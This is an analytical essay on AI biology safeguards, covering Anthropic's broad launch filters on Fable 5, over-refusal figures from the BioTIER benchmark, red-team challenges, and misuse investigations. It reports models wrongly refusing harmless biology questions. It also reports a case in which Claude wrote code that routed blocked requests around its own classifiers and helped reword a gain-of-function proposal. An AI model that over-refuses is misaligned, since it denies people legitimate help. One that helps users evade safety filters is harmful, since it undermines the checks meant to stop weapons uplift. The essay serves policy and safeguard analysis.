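Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers had been running on its strongest models for just over a year when Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. They covered a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. On Fable 5, Anthropic added new classifiers that covered most of biology and chemistry.

In its launch post, Anthropic gave two reasons for no longer trusting the narrow set. It had become worried about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5, the same underlying model, outperformed software built specifically for proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

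Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly launched the model with an overly broad filter that blocked almost all biology queries, because refining the filter first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Across all the topics the new classifiers covered, including cybersecurity, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

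Over the following weeks Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. On 7 August it reported that, in its own testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. People asking about test results, symptoms or schoolwork now mostly got Fable 5's own answers, and clinicians got more help. Dual-use requests still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so the revision did little or nothing for the doctoral student with the ailing virus. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

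The 85% reduction is in all fallbacks, whether or not they were mistakes. If the launch filter diverted 100 biology requests, the revised one would divert about 15. The other 85 may all have been harmless, or a few dangerous ones may now get through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but did not give a miss rate alongside the 85%. A company can reduce false positives by making its classifier more accurate or by blocking less, and outsiders would need both error rates to tell how much each contributed here.

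A sceptic can point out that after a year of running biology classifiers, Anthropic could still do no better on Fable 5's launch day than block nearly the whole subject. Screening for a short list of weapons questions had taught it little about which requests to block from a skilled team whose work looks like ordinary research. Refusal rates did not stay low either. The narrow classifiers had flagged 0.05% of queries, while Fable 5's launch filters could interrupt up to 5% of sessions. The figures are not directly comparable, because a session contains many queries and the new filters covered more topics, but the difference is very large.

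Defenders can answer that without the practice, Anthropic might not have made a general release in June. In April it had given Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, only to a limited group and made wider release conditional on stronger safeguards. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product head, said in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 largely because it felt more confident in its guardrails. The revision then took 59 days.

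Both readings fit the record, because Anthropic's practice helped with only part of the job. The company could reuse its method of writing rules, generating examples and retraining, but not the old boundary, and it had no good new one ready. The case best supports the scheduling benefit described earlier, a faster release and a faster repair.

Nobody knows how much time experience with running classifiers saves a company. Anthropic ran its first classifiers on Opus 4 about four months after it published the method, though it had been developing the method for longer. This suggests that experience saves months rather than years, at least once someone has published a method.

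Launching with such blunt classifiers was also partly a choice. Rewriting rules and consulting experts do not require a released product, so Anthropic could have done much of the August work before launch if it had started earlier or delayed the June release. The launch did provide real blocked requests. Anthropic had begun keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, in part to identify false positives, but it has not said how much of the revision came from that data.

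Progress on the harder line has been slow, as the filters on Fable 5.2 show. Anthropic made a similar choice in cybersecurity, where it launched Fable 5.1 with a deliberately wide safety margin. Fable 5.1's filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but Anthropic expected them to trigger more often than those on Opus 5. Anthropic seems to block a wide range of requests when a model's abilities jump, then unblock the easy cases.

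### Refusing more without refusing everything

A company that reports only how much it blocks, or only how little, can look better by moving its cut-off. SecureBio's BioTIER prompts test for both under-blocking and over-blocking. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, class 398 of the 542 prompts as requests that a model should refuse from the general public, and 144 as harmless questions that it should answer. They ran each prompt ten times on 52 models from ten developers.

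The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the risky prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models thus had the highest refusal rates for both risky and harmless prompts. The harmless questions that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused clustered in subjects close to the dangerous ones.

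Anthropic's models have also not steadily improved at answering harmless prompts. The other strongly safeguarded Claude models, from Opus 4 in 2025 to Opus 4.8 in May 2026, answered between 86.3% and 89.4% of them. Opus 4.7, released a month before Opus 4.8, did worse than models a year older. If experience had been the main influence, the newer models should have done better.

The most encouraging result came on 2 July 2026, when the researchers gave the same prompts to four models they had tested weeks earlier. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the risky prompts, up from 45.5%, while its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. None of its refusals in the first run came from a filter outside the model, but nearly all did in the second. Marshall and colleagues conclude that refusals of high-risk requests can increase without more refusals of benign ones.

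That conclusion seems right for ordinary biology questions. It holds less well for professional scientists, because 149 of the 398 risky prompts concern dual-use research that SecureBio thinks verified researchers should be able to ask about. When a model refuses to answer one of these prompts from an unverified virologist, BioTIER counts the refusal as correct. Gemini's refusals increased on both the most dangerous topics and the dual-use ones, so some of the added refusals would probably hinder researchers. The test also used single questions with no attempt to get around the safeguards, and it did not measure whether the answers would have helped an attacker.

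Gemini's improvement also complicates the preparation argument. If Google could add an effective filter to a released model in weeks, long preparation looks less necessary, although Google may have spent much longer building that filter. Two other models became less strict on the risky prompts, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falling from 67.2% to 52.3% and xAI's Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%. Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. Marshall and colleagues do not establish why the two models loosened, and OpenAI and xAI may have intended it. But a company's safeguards evidently do not get stricter just because it has run them for longer.

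The researchers also found a topic, unnamed for safety reasons, that most of the 52 models discussed freely whenever prompted about it. It accounted for 42–45% of the risky prompts that the four strictest Claude models wrongly answered. Anthropic had run live filters for about a year without fixing this weakness, which a few hundred questions written by specialists revealed.

### Whether learning requires blocking

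Anthropic's main evidence that its classifiers now refuse less often is a 0.05% refusal rate, which comes from a test in which the new system blocked nobody. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system as a "shadow deployment", in the background as described earlier, while Anthropic's existing classifiers presumably went on blocking. The test measured the flag rate, how much computing the system used and the share of traffic that the probe passed on.

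A company that logs a classifier's flags without acting on them still has to work out which flags were mistakes. If, hypothetically, a product handles 100 million queries a month and the classifier flags 0.05% of them, that produces 50,000 flags, and staff can read only a sample. Often they will not be able to tell from the text whether someone claiming to be a virologist is one. If the company blocked the flagged queries, users' complaints would help identify mistakes, although an attacker can also write a convincing complaint. Logging can help the company judge the value of falling back to a weaker model, since it can generate both models' answers to the same flagged question and compare them.

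The main drawback is that a dangerous answer still reaches the person who asked for it. A company that is only preparing can accept this because it believes its model is harmless. Anthropic could not accept it with Fable 5, because its tests indicated that the model could give an attacker significant uplift.

During the preceding year, however, Anthropic could have run a broad biology classifier on its weaker models' traffic without enforcing it, alongside the narrow one that it did enforce. It would have collected a year of real examples near the dual-use boundary without blocking any more biologists. Anthropic mentions no such trial in its launch post or its August account. The most useful lesson of the case for defenders of early safeguards is probably to practise with the filter that the next model will need.

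Logging also lets a company find attacks that the live filter missed. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes running more powerful classifiers over conversations afterwards, when speed no longer matters. Anthropic planned to run the same monitors on its bug bounty, where it knows who the attackers are and can count how many of them the monitors catch. Nobody can calculate the share of attacks that got through in ordinary traffic, because the total number is unknown.

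Paid testing is the best source of information on the attacks that classifiers miss. In Anthropic's first large exercise, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking the 2025 prototype, and none got answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single method. In a week-long public challenge in February 2025, 339 people got past at least the first question. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but then four people did. They needed about 50 hours each, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. Testers can also find faults outside the classifier. In the earlier exercise, an apparent breakthrough came from an error in the surrounding software, which let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had fired.

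Anthropic acknowledges that this evidence has limits. The public challenge used questions about chemical weapons, and its classifiers were larger and allowed more false positives than those Anthropic later put on its products. The challenge was also easier for attackers than real life in some ways, because an automated grader showed people when an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week to give participants a fixed target. In 2026, specialists outside the bounty programme found general ways around an intermediate design, which the bounty hunters had failed to do. Paid attackers also teach a company almost nothing about false positives, because they aren't doing legitimate work, such as vaccine experiments, that a classifier might wrongly block.

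A company can study false positives under real enforcement by blocking flagged queries for a small share of its users and comparing them with the rest to see how often people rephrase, give up or complain. If a classifier flags a share f of queries, a trial of n queries produces about k = f·n flags, and the relative uncertainty in the measured rate is roughly 1/√k. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 queries yields two or three flags, which is too few to learn anything. A sample of 200,000 yields about 100 flags and an uncertainty of about 10%. A popular assistant handles that many queries in far less than a day. A random sample would include few biologists, so the company would need to recruit them to learn how the classifier affects them.

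Small trials are much worse for learning about attackers. If one user in ten million is trying to build a weapon (another invented figure), a trial on 100,000 users has about a 1% chance of including one. An attacker who was included could open a second account, which would probably be outside the trial. Blocking for everyone prevents this, so a company that wants to see how determined people respond to a filter has to enforce it widely or pay testers to imitate them. Paid testers can reproduce much of this behaviour. Anthropic estimates in its safeguards report that it can often fix a newly discovered weakness in one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, and it can practise such fixes on the weaknesses that bounty hunters find.

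Full enforcement does put pressure on a company that the other methods do not. When Fable 5 turned away people asking about their blood tests, users mocked it in public, and Anthropic removed most of those blocks within two months. If a filter only logs the requests it would have blocked, the company faces no public embarrassment, and managers who want to ship a model can easily ignore the log. A company could put some of that pressure on itself by publishing its false positive rate for biology every month, including the rate in logging mode, and having an outside group check the sample.

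## Reviewers, investigators and vetted access

A company that runs classifiers also needs reviewers to read flagged conversations, investigators to work out who is behind an account, and other staff to decide which scientists may have looser filters. The argument for preparing early applies to these people as much as to the classifiers. Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier in about two months. If assembling and training a good team takes longer than that, an early start may matter more for the staff than for the classifiers.

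### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI described its review process in June 2025. When a monitor classifies an answer about biology as unsafe, it blocks the answer and starts an automated review, and human reviewers step in when needed. If OpenAI finds misuse, it can suspend the account and investigate the user further, and in egregious cases it may notify the police.

Automated review has to come before human review because attackers are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has 10 million users, 10 of whom are trying to build a weapon. A monitor that flags 9 of the 10 and one in every thousand harmless users would flag about 10,000 accounts. Only about one in 1,100 of these would belong to an attacker, and one reviewer spending half an hour on each would need two and a half years to read them all. If an automated review clears 95% of the harmless accounts and keeps 8 of the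 9 attackers, the reviewer has 508 accounts to read, which takes about six weeks. But a reviewer who misjudges 5% of the remaining harmless accounts will ban 25 innocent people along with the 8 attackers.

Running monitors on a current model, as OpenAI did with o3, lets a company replace these invented numbers with real ones.

Reviewers need to know enough biology to judge whether an experiment is dangerous, and enough about how people disguise accounts and trick models to judge whether a user is hiding something. Few people know both. OpenAI reported this shortage among its red teamers, the people it engages to attack its safeguards. Most of them don't know enough about biological risk to judge whether an answer is harmful, and most biologists have little experience of breaking models. OpenAI works with both groups and pairs them for its most sophisticated tests. It did not say the same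 of its reviewers, but they need a similar mix of skills, so they are presumably hard to find too.

Investigators also have to be quick, but not as quick as a filter, which has to decide within seconds. A weapons project would probably take months, so an investigator who needs a week to understand an account can still be in time.

### Five cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the fullest public account of such investigations. The report, published in September, was the source of the news that the company had blocked scientists. It covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its biology section consists of five cases, none of which involved Fable or Mythos.

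One investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work, called gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger property, can contribute to vaccines. Judging by the application, the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange, these details together worried Anthropic enough to look further.

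Anthropic's investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent its traffic through computers in the United States and used a service that keeps no record of conversations. Its developers had built their own fallback, which used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and wrote a test for its software that failed whenever a forbidden biology request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of that code, since the operator had presented the job as a way of reducing over-refusal. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit documents that stressed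 what the altered virus had lost rather than what it had gained.

Another researcher was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, and planned experiments on mutations linked to spread through the air. This person used Claude through a rented American server and exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks. All the messages went to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger models block such work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less uplift than a stronger model would have given. This is good evidence for the tiered safeguards described earlier, although the estimate is Anthropic's own.

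In the other three cases the classifiers let most or all of the work through. A reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and one customer had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the project was about weakening a virus. The last two researchers were designing toxins and venom-derived molecules, largely for medical purposes. One of them told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain proteins vague in progress reports for a national research programme. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, and these projects fell outside that area. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region, not for their biology.

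Only the chikungunya investigation clearly started with a classifier. Anthropic does not explain how it discovered the bird flu researcher. In the reseller case, it mentions a randomly generated email address and proxy servers shared with a group of accounts it had already banned, which someone who knew no biology could have spotted. The biologists were probably needed afterwards, to tell a worrying grant application from a routine one.

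Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. It presents the cases as evidence that researchers tied to "state actors of concern" routinely get around its controls, not as evidence that Claude is helping anyone towards an imminent attack. It also points out that a scientist may not know what a project is for. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that they were doing basic or defensive work. This is a fair point, but it is hard to use as a rule. If a scientist's innocent intentions don't clear a project, nearly any state-funded virologist in a rival country remains a suspect, and reviewers have to decide based on the scientist's employer.

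A Reuters article in Business Standard, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI drug programme*, noted some scepticism about the findings. Outsiders can't check them because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and the research techniques. It had good reason to, since identifying the scientists could put them in danger.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. Anthropic does not say how many of the 35 its classifiers blocked, how many accounts it banned, or whether the civilian projects kept their access. The search covered only institutions that Anthropic already had reason to watch, so the results can't be used to estimate how often reviewers flag biologists elsewhere, such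 as at a Canadian hospital.

Outsiders can't judge the reviewers' skill without knowing how many accounts they examined, how many they banned, and how many of those bans they later reversed. Anthropic gives none of these totals for the biology cases and mentions no way for a banned scientist to contest the decision. Its work on hacking is further along. In a separate analysis, it examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified the attackers' techniques using a standard database. The analysis includes only bans with enough detail to study, but readers can look for patterns in it, which they can't do with five selected biology cases.

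Bans also seem to achieve less than the filters do. The chikungunya platform was running again within days of losing its accounts, whereas the filters kept the bird flu researcher on weak models throughout the work. The investigators' work was probably most useful because it let them warn other companies and governments and showed how people evade the filters.

### Who gets looser filters

Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that a classifier can't reliably separate a drug project from a weapons project when both involve the same technical questions. It now thinks vetted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities.

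OpenAI was already writing rules for vetted institutions in June 2025. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes the resulting program, which is for selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. An institution has to ask its account representative for an application. OpenAI then considers the institution's governance, biosafety and security controls, and intended use of the models. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weapons or other acute risks and continues to monitor users for abuse.

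The doctoral student with the ailing virus could not apply herself. Her university would need a contract with OpenAI and would have to decide that applying was worthwhile. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, and a student at a small institution without a contract is likely to face the most.

OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme, launched on 29 May 2026, gives vetted researchers and government agencies working on defences against outbreaks free use of the company's most powerful biology model, according to the Miami Herald. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says the company will also provide launch support to trusted developers, and its examples include epidemiological modelling, early detection and screening. A team developing vaccines might qualify, since the first participants'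 work extends to medical countermeasures, but a laboratory studying how an obscure virus copies itself would have a harder time making its case. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* set out a broader plan for using AI to identify threats earlier and develop countermeasures.

Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program. In August 2026, before it opened, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered a team plan to principal investigators, the scientists who lead laboratories, at academic and non-profit institutions. Once Anthropic has checked an investigator's position, the investigator can add the rest of the laboratory. Any researcher could also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. The offer included subscriptions, credits and software, but not looser biology filters, which came under a separate arrangement. When it released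 Fable 5.1 in early September, Anthropic announced that it had set up an access programme with the US government for the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1 and expected to open enrolment for scientists soon. By then Anthropic had been running biology classifiers for more than 15 months, though it may have made individual exemptions.

OpenAI gives no figures for applicants, approvals or waiting times in its description of the special access programme, and comparable figures for Anthropic's biology programme are hard to find. The nearest guide is Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes its three tiers. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware, within a few days. Reviews for Red Team Access, which adds authorised simulated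 attacks, may take a few weeks, and qualifying organisations get Defense Access while they wait. Individual researchers can't apply for Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for the third tier, which has the fewest blocks and is meant for those who test systems such as power grids.

Anthropic also measured the effect of its access tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated cyber operations, five times each, under the filters of different tiers. Without verification, the filters blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The exercises imitate attacks, so a tier for defenders should block most of them. But if biology programmes have similar tiers, a scientist could pass the checks and still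 lose most of the help she applied for. A company that published only its number of approvals would not reveal this.

Vetting can also admit the wrong people or exclude harmless ones. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, so a check of credentials alone might have let that person in. A scientist doing harmless work in a country that Anthropic does not serve has no programme to apply to, and may use the same covert resellers as everyone else there.

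### Other ways to build the same skills

Reviewers could get much of their practice even if the classifiers blocked no one. They need flagged conversations to read, and a classifier in shadow deployment, which only logs its flags, can supply them. Anthropic's investigators learned about the orthopoxvirus and toxin projects even though the classifiers had let most of that work through.

Blocking requests to a weak model can hinder investigators. After the ban, the chikungunya platform sent its biology requests to more permissive models, where Anthropic could no longer read them. The bird flu researcher stayed on models that answered, so Anthropic could follow the research plan for weeks while the researcher gained little. Anthropic values being able to see such conversations, and writes that scientists' conversations can reveal information useful for defence. If a model can't help much with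 a weapon, a company may learn more by watching suspicious users than by turning them away, provided that it keeps enough data.

Defenders of early blocking can reply that investigators learned some things only because the filters blocked people's requests. If Claude had answered everything, nobody would have built a fallback to a rival's model or a test to keep requests away from Claude. It would be worse for a company to see such evasion for the first time on a truly dangerous model. This seems right, but Anthropic ran those filters on its strongest models of the time as a precaution, because it could no longer show that the models were safe, and what it learned about evasion was a by-product.

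Some of the investigators' skill has little to do with biology. The same threat intelligence team pursues hackers, fraudsters, weapons makers and companies that copy Claude's abilities by querying it on a huge scale. Many of these rely on the same trade in proxies and false accounts, so Anthropic would have had to learn how to trace them even without biological safeguards.

Companies can also bring in biologists through ordinary hiring and acquisitions. Reuters reported, in the article carried by Business Standard, that Anthropic had built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, which its head of life sciences confirmed, and had bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. People who run experiments every day can tell a reviewer whether a protocol would work and what it is normally for. They are less likely to know how a state hides a weapons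 programme, so they would still need to work alongside investigators on real cases.

Governments can also train some of these people. In October 2026, the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will bring together specialists in AI and biology. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them. The lab will work with the UK's health security, animal health and defence science agencies. It will start by trying to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster, neither of which involves refusing scientists' requests.

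However, the lab is only a partial example of capacity built without safeguards. Two-thirds of its possible funding comes from the companies, and much of that is model credits and trusted access, which OpenAI will provide through Rosalind Biodefense. Without the access programmes, the lab would have to find another way to use the models' restricted abilities. It may also compete with the companies for the few people who understand both fields, at least until it has trained more of them. Its first projects do not include reviewing flagged accounts, so a company that wants good reviewers will still have to train them on its own cases.

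## Whether early safeguards become a common standard

A company's filters and reviewers are useful to it whether or not other developers copy them. Defenders of early safeguards also claim that the first companies to adopt them create a norm, so that by the time models become dangerous, every serious developer will have safeguards, and one without them will have to explain itself to customers and governments. An early start would then also protect people from other companies' models. If no norm forms, an attacker can pick the model with the weakest safeguards, and the careful company will have achieved much less.

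A practice can spread in four ways. Competitors may imitate it, an industry body may describe it as good practice, developers may start measuring themselves with the same test, or a government may require it by law. The first three have begun among AI companies. The best evidence on legal requirements comes from companies that make DNA to order.

### Imitation, a shared list and a shared test

Anthropic and OpenAI described their biological safeguards within weeks of each other in 2025, and Google had added an external filter to Gemini 3.1 Pro by July 2026. The companies may have imitated one another, but all three were watching their models get better at biology, and each could have reached the same decision alone. A strong norm would also have narrowed the differences between developers, yet in the BioTIER tests, about a year after Anthropic introduced its classifiers, some models still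 refused almost none of the risky questions while others refused almost all.

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief is probably the nearest thing the industry has to a shared description of good practice. It lists safeguards for biology, with the limitations of each, and marks how settled they are. It classes custom-trained classifiers, long-term monitoring of accounts, staged release and the filtering of training data as measures that some members' safety frameworks mention but others don't. It classes identity checks on users as experimental or proposed, although Anthropic and OpenAI now both run them. The Forum describes the list as non-prescriptive and does not say which combination works best, so a member could agree with the whole brief without running classifiers like Anthropic's. The brief gives companies and regulators a common vocabulary, which they would need before they could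 agree on a minimum standard.

Developers also seem to be moving toward a shared way to measure safeguards. In November 2026 Reflection AI, an American developer, published its first open-weight model, Beam, with a safety chapter that covers biological weapons. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses harmful requests or steers away from them 88.9% of the time, and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures average over many categories of harm, so they reveal little about biology, but like BioTIER they cover both harmful and harmless requests. If developers published BioTIER's two rates with every release, customers could compare models directly, though they would still have no agreed pass mark.

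### How DNA suppliers came to check their orders

Scientists can order DNA by sending the sequence they need to a supplier, which makes it and ships it to them. Suppliers that screen orders compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who is buying. This closely resembles AI safeguards, since the sequence check works like a classifier, the customer check is a form of vetted access, and almost all customers are harmless.

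*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening of DNA orders back to the early 2000s. In 2002 scientists in New York reported making infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first suppliers to screen its orders, had agreed after the anthrax letters of 2001 to be the test site for a screening program. Many other suppliers did not screen. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a short fragment of the smallpox genome to a London address. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium, partly because they wanted sensible regulation in place before anything bad happened. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually lapsed.

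The best support in this history for the claim that early adopters create a norm comes from 2009, when a group of German suppliers was drafting a code that would have human experts examine suspicious matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper alternative that replaced human analysis with an automatic check against a preselected list, which they would keep updating. Critics objected that many companies were already doing better than that, and by September the proposal's backers had withdrawn it. In November, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined three other manufacturers to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol required expert review. Enough suppliers had already adopted the stricter practice that the cheaper one seemed to lower the standard.

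The early adopters also influenced the government. The US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010, after the consortium had judged the draft largely consistent with its own protocol. Some people in the industry thought the official version was weaker than what they already did. By 2015, a review had found that voluntary compliance was pervasive. *Double-Edged DNA*, an early article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, had argued for this kind of self-regulation because formal rules are slow to write and hard to change. The record partly supports that argument. The consortium revised its protocol in 2017, 2020 and 2024, while the government took 13 years to replace its 2010 guidance, even though that guidance was only voluntary.

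Turning the norm into an obligation took longer still. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the government tie research funding to the use of suppliers that screen. The White House published a framework with that condition in September 2024. In January 2025 the new administration revoked the executive order behind it. In May it ordered a replacement within 90 days, but the replacement took 18 months to appear, and in the meantime suppliers didn't know what to prepare for. On 2 October 2026, Ram pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not come out, although the older standard was due to change in 11 days from looking for sequences that resemble listed threats to looking for dangerous functions.

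The voluntary system also had large gaps. The consortium grew from five members in 2009 to 23 by 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Suppliers had to demonstrate their screening to join, but nobody tested it again afterwards. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a global map on which only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. That count treats small and large companies equally, and some suppliers may screen without advertising it, so the share of orders screened is probably much higher than one in ten.

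More worryingly, most of the companies tested that had adopted the norm also failed to stop a test order that Zakaria and colleagues describe. An invented organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. Membership showed that a company had agreed to screen, but it was a poor guide to whether the screening would stop a determined buyer. Similarly, an AI developer could announce a biology classifier and appear to follow the norm while its filter misses most attacks.

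Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. A competitor that skips screening may win the order. AI companies face similar pressure. The chikungunya platform that Anthropic banned had already arranged to send its refused requests to a competitor's model.

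### From a norm to a legal duty

On 3 June 2026 scientists, AI executives and former officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory for suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA and for makers of synthesis machines. Two American policy organisations, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. In the full text, in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories concede that the evidence about the present threat is mixed. They base their case on how fast AI is improving and on the low cost of screening. They also want suppliers to keep records of orders, so that investigators can trace a threat that gets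 past screening.

This version of the preparation argument places a small burden on scientists, which may explain why people who disagree about AI could sign it. The signatories also asked for no new duty on AI developers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* considers it an advantage of DNA screening that the cost falls mainly on DNA suppliers.

Eryney Marrogi, a medical student who has worked in biological engineering, objected to the proposals within a week in *America Can’t Afford AI Biosecurity Theater* (Marrogi, 2026). Its subheading includes the prediction that new laws would be "another win for China". In his own summary, Marrogi accepts that biosecurity is important but thinks that the way the leading AI companies are pushing legislation harms the biotechnology industry.

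Suppliers mostly don't share his worry about legislation. Gammack asks for enforceable rules, and major American synthesis companies have endorsed a law covering the whole US market. But their support isn't conclusive, since a large supplier may welcome a rule that its smaller rivals can hardly afford. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) favour mandatory screening but warn of this. Checks could also hurt start-up customers by delaying their orders.

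Mehta and Hopkins offer a partial answer on China. American customers buy about 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so a law requiring screening for every sale in the United States would also bind Chinese and other foreign suppliers that want those customers. Chinese suppliers could still sell to laboratories at home with fewer checks, and China, which has about a third of the world's suppliers, has no national screening rule. Some of its largest suppliers have joined the consortium voluntarily.

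The White House issued its replacement policy on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that print DNA inside a laboratory) from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years, the period that the consortium set in 2009. NIST will attack the screening systems to see whether they work, which addresses the weakness that the influenza test exposed. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees.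 What about everyone else?*

A rule with penalties will be in full force about 26 years after the first voluntary screening and nearly 18 years after the consortium was founded. It still leaves out private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no such funding. Suppliers that serve both groups may screen everyone, but they are not required to. Bills before Congress would cover more of the market, and the European Union is considering its own binding rule.

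Biosecurity specialists welcomed the policy with reservations, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, which cites an article in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks an attacker could still split a purchase into pieces below the length limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the new requirements do not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST has enough money for the work. The biosecurity group Sentinel Bio still aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

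### Why AI may not follow the same path

The history of DNA synthesis screening supports a modest version of the claim that early safeguards become a common standard. Early adopters wrote a model standard, made a cheaper one hard to defend, and gave the government something to copy. But they did not get most of the world's suppliers to show that they screen, and making screening a legal duty took a separate push, driven partly by fear of AI.

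AI developers have one advantage over DNA suppliers in setting a common standard, because far fewer of them are at the frontier. The leaders of four companies could sign the same letter in June. A handful of companies that watch each other closely could form a norm in a year or two.

The comparison with DNA screening is less encouraging in other respects. A DNA supplier makes every order itself, so one that starts screening late still stops dangerous orders from then on. An AI developer that has published a model's weights cannot add safeguards to the copies other people already have. Screening DNA is also easier, because a supplier compares a sequence with known threats, while a classifier has to judge from a few sentences whether a user who seems to be a student troubleshooting a virus experiment really is one. This difference is shrinking, since AI can now design proteins that keep a dangerous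 function without resembling any listed threat.

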